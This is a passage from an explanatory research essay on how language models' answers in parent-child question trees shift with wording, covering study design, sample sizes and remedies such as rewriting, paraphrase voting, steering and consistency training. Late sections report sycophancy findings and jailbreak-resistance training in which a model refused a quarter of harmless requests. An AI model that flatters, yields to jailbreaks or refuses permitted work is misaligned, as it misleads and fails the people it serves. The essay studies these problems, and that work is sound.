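Even careful judges will meet borderline cases. In *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026), a question asked for two terms that describe weather, and a paraphrase changed the option "wind direction and amount of erosion" to a clause about how much erosion occurs and which way the wind blows. Both annotators objected because the question had asked for terms. Pairs that either judge rejects should go into a separate group, because they show how often the parent changes its own question rather than whether the child is sensitive to wording.

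The child should answer both the original subquestion and the reworded one many times. If the researcher repeats only the original, they could mistake extra noise in the answers to the reworded version for a wording effect.

The leading version also needs to be compared with a paraphrase, and *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) shows why. Swapping the patient's gender in 919 medical questions changed 14.9% of DeepSeek-R1's answers, but paraphrasing one sentence changed 14.1%, so the first figure alone is weak evidence of bias. In another test, 14 of 24 effects exceeded resampling noise, but 12 of those 14 disappeared when measured against a paraphrase.

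The control paraphrase should also change about as much text as the leading version does. On one medical question, Llama 3.1 8B's flip rate rose from 6% to 14% as the share of words changed by the paraphrase rose from 5% to 60%. If a leading question adds two words, the paraphrase should therefore change about two words, because a heavier paraphrase would make the comparison understate the effect of the leading wording.

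To measure the effect at the root, the researcher would give the parent each of the child's answers in turn, keep the other children's saved answers unchanged, and run the rest of the tree up to the root. A second run could let the parent generate follow-up questions, because following up on an odd answer may correct an error in a way the first run would miss.

People would answer the same subquestions with the same documents, and nobody would see two wordings of the same item. Their answers would then go to the same parent model, so any difference at the root would come from the child's role.

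### How many subquestions would it need?

Score yes as 1 and no as 0, and suppose the child answers each wording *m* times. As before, *p* and *q* are its chances of saying yes, and *d* = *p* − *q* is the shift. The quantity to estimate is *d*², the amount by which the flip rate exceeds resampling noise. For one subquestion, pair each answer to the original with an answer to the rewording and subtract. Multiplying two of these differences from separate pairs gives *d*² on average, so the researcher can average over all such products. The variance of that estimate is

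*V* = 2*t*²/(*m*(*m* − 1)) + 4*d*²*t*/*m*, where *t* = *p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*).

For an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level, the number of subquestions is roughly

7.84 × *V* / *d*⁴.

The table applies this to the earlier example, in which the chance of a yes answer falls from 90% to 70% at the child and from 75% to 65% at the root.

| Where the researcher measures the change | Subquestions needed with 2 answers per wording | Subquestions needed with 20 answers per wording |
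|---|---|---|
| At the node | 560 | 15 |
| At the root | 14,000 | 140 |

Halving the shift makes it about 25 times harder to detect with two answers per wording, so a study large enough to find an effect at the node could easily miss it at the root. Repeating the questions takes far fewer runs than adding new ones. Detecting the shift at the root takes about 57,000 runs in the first column and 5,400 in the second.

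The calculation assumes that rewording shifts the answers to every subquestion equally, but for many subquestions it will probably have no effect. A sensible target is therefore 200 subquestions, each from a different tree, with 20 answers to both the original and the reworded version. This requires 8,000 child answers for each model and each kind of rewording, plus the calls to pass every answer up to the root.

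The same design needs 8,000 human answers. If each person answered ten different subquestions at five minutes each, this would require 800 people and about 670 hours of work. The formula treats differences between people as noise, so they don't inflate the estimated effect. But because each person sees only one wording of each subquestion, the human figure would describe the group and not individuals.

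The same 200 subquestions could also settle the voting question if their correct answers are known. One parent would write five wordings of each subquestion, and five parents with separate contexts would each write one. If each wording produces a wrong answer 10% of the time, a vote would make about 20 mistakes when the errors are fully shared and about 2 when they are independent. If the five separate parents did no better than the single parent, the cause would be something all the parents share, such as the difficulty of the question, the model's habits, or an opinion in the root question they all read.

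## What makes answers depend less on wording, and at what cost?

Several methods make a model's answers less sensitive to wording, but most reduce only one kind of wording effect. For example, methods that stop a child from deferring to an opinion do little about a true but misleading premise. A developer can change the question before the child sees it, ask for several answers and compare them, or change the child itself. Almost all the measurements come from single questions, so we can only infer how much these methods would help a whole tree.

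### Rewriting the question

A developer can add a model that rewrites each of the parent's subquestions neutrally before the child answers it. The rewriter should see only the subquestion, because the root question or the parent's notes could bias it in the same way as the parent. This adds one model call per subquestion.

The best evidence for this method is still Dubois and colleagues' experiment with turning statements into questions, which measured flattery and not accuracy.

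A rewriter can remove pressure to agree, but it will have difficulty handling a premise that is true but misleading, such as that the trial needed 36 people and recruited 40. Without the trial report, it can't detect that the premise leaves something out. Deleting all the background as a precaution would also remove the required sample size of 36, which the child may need.

Even a faithful rewrite can turn a right answer into a wrong one. *FormInv* (2026) tests whether models still accept a true theorem when it is replaced by a paraphrase that passed an audit. Claude Sonnet rejected at least one rewording of 12.8% of the theorems it had accepted in their original form, and the smaller Claude Haiku did so for 39.6%. Sonnet accepted at least one rewording of only 6.7% of the false statements it had correctly rejected, and Haiku did so for 14.6%. These figures count an item as a failure if any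 of its rewordings failed, so a single rewrite would cause fewer errors. They also leave out the wrong answers that a rewrite would correct.

Whether rewriting is worthwhile depends on how often the parent's wording misleads the child. Suppose the rewriter repairs half of the misleading questions but spoils 3% of all questions by changing their meaning. If the parent's wording misleads the child 10% of the time, rewriting fixes 5 answers in 100 and breaks up to 3. At 2%, it fixes 1 and still breaks up to 3, so it would be better to rewrite only the questions that look slanted.

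### Limiting what a parent can say

A stricter approach is to limit which questions a parent can send. Paul Christiano made an early argument for this in *Universality and Security Amplification*, which is about keeping a group of workers cooperative. A large enough group can correct for a worker who occasionally misbehaves by chance, which Christiano calls reliability amplification. But a clever argument for sabotaging the project might corrupt every worker who reads it, so adding more copies of the same worker would not help. Security amplification means making the group harder to corrupt than any of its members.

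Christiano's proposal is to split every input into pieces too simple to contain such an attack. The complexity of a query *Q* is

*k*(*Q*) = −log *μ*(*Q*),

where *μ*(*Q*) is the chance that a certain random way of choosing queries would produce *Q*. The plan can work only if the simplest attack on a single worker is more complex than the pieces at the bottom of the tree.

A subquestion tends to be simpler than the question above it if many different questions could have led to it. For example, "When did it happen?" could be a subquestion of "Did this event help cause the Great Depression?" or of "Was this event a consequence of the Spanish flu?" If each question has 16 subquestions, Christiano's formula requires that no single parent question account for more than about 1/32 of the ways to reach a given subquestion.

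Christiano's idea for dealing with attacks also suggests a test for leading questions. "How many participants did the trial analyse?" doesn't reveal whether the parent favours a large number or a small one, but "Given the adequate sample, how strong is the result?" shows that the parent has already judged the sample adequate. A developer could allow only subquestions that don't reveal which answer the parent favours. A list of approved question forms would probably enforce this better than a limit on length, which would still allow short leading questions such as "The sample was large enough, wasn't it?"

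These restrictions require more calls. Instead of sending one subquestion about whether the sample was large enough, the parent would send two, one for the number of people the trial needed (36) and one for the number it analysed (32). It would then compare them itself, which works because the judgment depends only on those two numbers.

Other tasks are harder to split. Christiano's example is translation, where quality falls if no worker can read the whole sentence. If the task is split far enough, the workers may not know French at all and can only suggest consulting a dictionary. Christiano calls such a worker an "impoverished overseer" and leaves open whether enough such workers together could solve arbitrarily hard problems.

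It is also unclear how severe the limits need to be. Christiano felt fairly safe assuming that a set of 10⁸ queries contained no attack on a careful person, but unsafe assuming the same of 10³⁰ queries. These are intuitions about attacks on people, and they may not apply to language models or to leading questions, which are much milder and more common than attacks.

Restricting each message also doesn't stop a parent from asking a one-sided set of neutral questions.

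### Asking more than once

A parent can also keep the question the same, ask it in several wordings, and combine the answers. Repeating one wording is not a substitute for varying it. In *When Stability Fails* (2026), models received the same genetic data and two similar prompts asking for a ranked list of 20 genes. Even when each prompt gave very stable results on repeated runs, the two lists could differ, overlapping almost completely or hardly at all depending on the model.

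Averaging answers across paraphrases can cancel out the quirks of individual wordings, but not a slant that all of them share. Suppose the child has the trial report and, when asked neutrally whether the sample was large enough, wrongly says "yes" a hypothetical 20% of the time. If the parent believes the sample was large enough and writes five versions of the question, all five could lean toward "yes" and raise that error rate, and averaging the answers would not bring it back down to 20%.

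| The parent's wording | Chance that the child says "yes" |
|---|---|
| "The trial needed 36 people and recruited 40. Was the sample large enough?" | 70% |
| "With 40 recruits and a target of 36, did the study have enough participants?" | 80% |
| "The trial needed 36 people and 40 joined. Was its sample sufficient?" | 65% |
| "Did the trial, which needed 36 people and recruited 40, have a big enough sample?" | 75% |
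| "Was the sample size adequate, given a target of 36 and 40 recruits?" | 60% |

Each figure is the sum of three parts:

chance of "yes" = 20% (neutral rate) + 50% (shared slant) + quirk of the wording.

The effects of the paraphrases' individual quirks range from −10 to +10 points and cancel out, so the average is 70%. Fifty more paraphrases from the same parent would make that estimate more precise, but the rate with neutral wording is 20%. Correcting the error requires versions without the misleading premise, and a parent that doesn't recognise the premise as misleading is unlikely to write them.

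Asking a question in five wordings takes five calls at a single node. If each wording starts its own branch of the tree, the number of calls multiplies at every layer. With three layers of subquestions, the bottom layer would need 5³ = 125 times as many. Asking several versions only at the bottom of the tree, or only when an answer matters a great deal, takes far fewer calls.

For yes/no questions, two calls may be enough. The parent asks both questions in a flip pair in separate contexts, and relies on neither answer if they conflict. This detects a bias towards one answer word, but if both questions mention only the 40 recruits, the child may give consistent answers that are both wrong. The check also works only when the questions are true opposites, so it doesn't work for asking whether evidence is "strong" and whether it is "weak".

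Another option is to let the child answer in free text and have a second model record the verdict, as Huang did with moral dilemmas. This also takes two calls, or one if the parent can read the text itself. Free text lets the child report that the paper doesn't give the answer. But a misleading premise in the subquestion can still affect the free-text answer, and the second model will record whatever verdict results.

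### Having the child reconsider

The child can also generate the opposite wording itself. *DeFrame* (Lim, Kim and Whang, 2026) tested a method that uses four calls per question instead of one. The model answers the question, then rewrites it with the opposite framing, for example by replacing a claim that men are more rational with one that women are more emotional. It then uses both versions to write a short guideline for answering fairly and consistently, and revises its first answer.

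One test of DeFrame used BBQ, a set of questions that test whether models rely on social stereotypes. It measured framing disparity, the difference between a model's bias scores on positively and negatively framed questions. For Llama 3.2 3B on questions about disability, the scores were −13 and 28, a disparity of 41 points. Averaged over eight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, DeFrame reduced the disparity by 92%.

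This is less impressive than it sounds, because the test used questions whose correct answer was always "Unknown". The bias score is

(1 − accuracy) × (2 × share of biased answers − 1),

so a model that always answered "Unknown" would score zero with either framing. The result doesn't show that a child would still give a definite answer when the evidence supports one.

Lim and colleagues also tested the parts of the method separately. For Llama 3.1 8B, only asking the model to revise its answer reduced the disability gap from 12.3 to 2.1 points and the race gap from 6.0 to 1.0, but increased the gender gap from 3.9 to 5.1. The full method reduced the disability, race and gender gaps to 0.2, 0.8 and 2.5. Asking for a revision may therefore provide much of the benefit with fewer calls, though less reliably.

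### Changing the model's internal state

Framing effects can also be reduced without extra calls. In *Framing Matters*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave three small open models about 24,000 choices between two options in moral dilemmas, medical triage, court cases and conflicts between social roles. They reframed each choice by emphasising certain values, stressing short- or long-term consequences, or describing the outcome more vividly.

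Their method, VALIGN, has three parts. The first is a system prompt (a standing instruction) that tells the model to step back from how the situation is presented and let its core values guide its judgment. The other two change the hidden state *h*, the list of numbers that represents the prompt partway through the model's computation. VALIGN adds a direction *w* associated with the model's description of its own values. It then removes whatever lies along four directions, *v*₁ to *v*₄, in which changes of time frame and vividness tend to move the hidden state:

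*h*′ = (*h* + *αw*) − the part of (*h* + *αw*) along *v*₁, …, *v*₄,

where *α* sets how strongly to push towards *w*. The table shows how often reframing changed a model's choice.

| Model | No remedy | System prompt only | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.6% | 20.8% | 13.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 21.9% | 21.0% | 18.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 32.3% | 22.0% | 21.1% |

For Qwen, the system prompt alone produced nearly all of the reduction. This is useful because the rest of the method requires access to the model's internals, which developers don't have with most closed models.

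The first column also overstates the effect of framing, because plain paraphrases changed about 16–20% of choices on average. Much of the instability was therefore not caused by differences in values, time or vividness.

Other prompts that seem sensible made answers depend much more on wording. An instruction to evaluate the options objectively raised the flip rate to 51–53%. Random choices between two options would flip 50% of the time, so this instruction may have disrupted the models' answers generally. Asking for reasoning before the decision also raised the flip rate, although reasoning reduced the largest yes/no leans in the newer models in Huang's study.

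The internal changes can also make answers depend more on wording. When Hwang and colleagues left out the step that removes the four directions, Llama's flip rate on choices with a changed time frame rose to 46%, from 30% with no remedy. They found those directions by studying particular kinds of framing, so the protection may not work when a parent slants its questions in other ways.

### Training for consistent answers

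Training can make a model ignore a cue without extra calls or special instructions. In *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) first had GPT-3.5 Turbo answer ordinary multiple-choice questions with step-by-step reasoning. They then added to each question a user's suggestion of a randomly chosen answer, and trained the model to give its original response anyway. The training didn't require knowing the correct answers, because the targets were the model's own responses to the unmodified questions.

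The researchers then tested the model on new questions, with the familiar cue and with eight others. The table shows how much more often the model gave the suggested wrong answer when the cue was present or, for "Are you sure?" and option order, how often its answer changed. The middle column gives results for a control model trained on its own responses to clean questions.

| Cue | Before training | Control | Consistency training |
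|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (used in training) | 23% | 16% | 3% |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50% | 39% | 17% |
| Worked example with a wrong answer | 36% | 28% | 10% |
| Irrelevant fact about one option | 14% | 12% | 6% |
| Argument for a wrong answer | 67% | 72% | 59% |
| Order of two options | 51% | 48% | 49% |

Across the eight cues not used in training, the average rate fell from 43% to 27%, compared with 38% for the control. Training on many paraphrases of the user's suggestion reduced the rate on these cues by 37%, but only by 20% when the training data used a single version.

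The training worked much better against a suggested answer than against a bad argument. Chua and colleagues think the model copies flawed steps from the argument, whereas most other cues draw it towards a particular option. This is a serious limitation for trees, where a child is probably more likely to receive a misleading premise than a suggested answer.

A model can learn to ignore a user's opinion and remain just as sensitive to ordinary rewording. Researchers asked a model each of 600 questions in ten ways and measured how much its answers varied. Their entropy was 1.01 bits before training and 1.10 bits after it, the same as for the control.

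Other training methods target paraphrases directly. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) describes one approach that trains on many versions of each prompt and another that penalises a model when its answers to equivalent versions differ. In *Flip-Flop Consistency* (2025), the model answers several versions of a prompt and is trained towards the majority answer. Across 11 datasets, this improved agreement and average performance, including on prompt formats not used in training. The extra computation is done once, during training, whereas voting repeats it for every question. But if most versions get the same wrong answer, the training will reinforce that answer.

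Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, applied Chua and colleagues' method to newer models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash. They also tried training the model's internal activations, instead of its words, to match those from the clean prompt. Both versions reduced sycophancy about equally well without lowering accuracy on a general-knowledge test. They recommend generating the target responses with the model being trained, because training on responses from the much older GPT-3.5 gave worse results, so a developer would have to repeat the process for each new model.

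These methods also need a clean version of every question, one without the biasing cue. A researcher can easily make one by deleting a cue such as "I think the answer is A". For the question about the 40 recruits, somebody would first have to notice that the premise was misleading. Chua and colleagues point out that a clean version is impossible when the bias comes from option order, since the options have to appear in some order.

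### When the wording should change the answer

Changing a question's wording often changes its meaning, so the main risk of making a child less sensitive to wording is that it may answer a different question from the one asked. For example, when asked "Did the study recruit enough participants?", it might answer about the number analysed.

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, distinguish changes that should leave the answer alone from changes that should alter it in a predictable way. If *f*(*x*) is the model's answer to *x*, and *g* is a change to the question, the two requirements are

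*f*(*g*(*x*)) = *f*(*x*) and *f*(*g*(*x*)) = *g*′(*f*(*x*)),

where *g*′ is the corresponding change to the answer. "Did the study analyse enough participants?" should get the same answer as "Was the sample large enough?", while "Was the sample too small?" should get the opposite one. Training only on the first requirement would reward a model for saying "no" to everything. Adding opposite questions would penalise it, and Pres and colleagues recommend combining consistency with ordinary training on correct answers for a similar reason.

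Consistency also preserves any flaws in the original answer. Irpan and colleagues warn that their method could make a model consistently unsafe, so they trained only on cases where the model had behaved well on the clean prompt. Pres and colleagues cite work by Africa and Mani (2026) in which consistency training made models built to study sycophancy more sycophantic.

Several of these experiments measured losses. After Chua and colleagues' training, accuracy fell from 52.4% to 45.0% on tasks that required the model to repeat a user's mistakes. This is the clearest example of a model ignoring text that it needed. A worker answering a subquestion could fail in the same way if it had to quote a flawed claim exactly so that another worker could check it.

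Apart from this damage, the model followed ordinary instructions about as well as before, and its accuracy on clean questions fell only from 62.9% to 61.5%. The consistency training probably didn't cause that drop, since the control fell slightly further, to 61.1%.

Irpan and colleagues found a different loss when they trained Gemini to resist jailbreaks, prompts that disguise a harmful request. Training on the model's words left 5.7% of attacks successful, but the model answered only 75.5% of harmless requests that looked suspicious. Training on its activations left 38.1% of attacks successful, and the model answered 88.3% of the harmless requests. There were fewer than 200 harmless requests, so the size of the difference between those two answer rates is uncertain. The researchers expect that adding harmless requests to the training data would help.

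VALIGN had the largest measured loss. On the role-conflict questions, it lowered Mistral's accuracy by 18.8 points to 42.1% when the framing emphasised certain values, which is worse than guessing between two options. Llama lost 5 to 14 points, depending on the framing, while Qwen gained 1 to 17. All three models improved on medical triage. Hwang and colleagues suggest that pushing a model towards its own values may conflict with questions about which obligation comes first. Steadier answers can therefore be less accurate, so a developer needs to check accuracy on the kind of question the tree will contain.

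None of these tests directly compares questions that look almost the same but have different correct answers, such as the ones about recruiting and analysing. Suppose a child answers "no" to both of those and to "Was the sample large enough?" The analysing and sample questions mean the same thing, so the child would get full marks on a test of paraphrases alone. Including the recruiting question would reveal the mistake, and training on similar questions, with their own correct answers, might prevent it.
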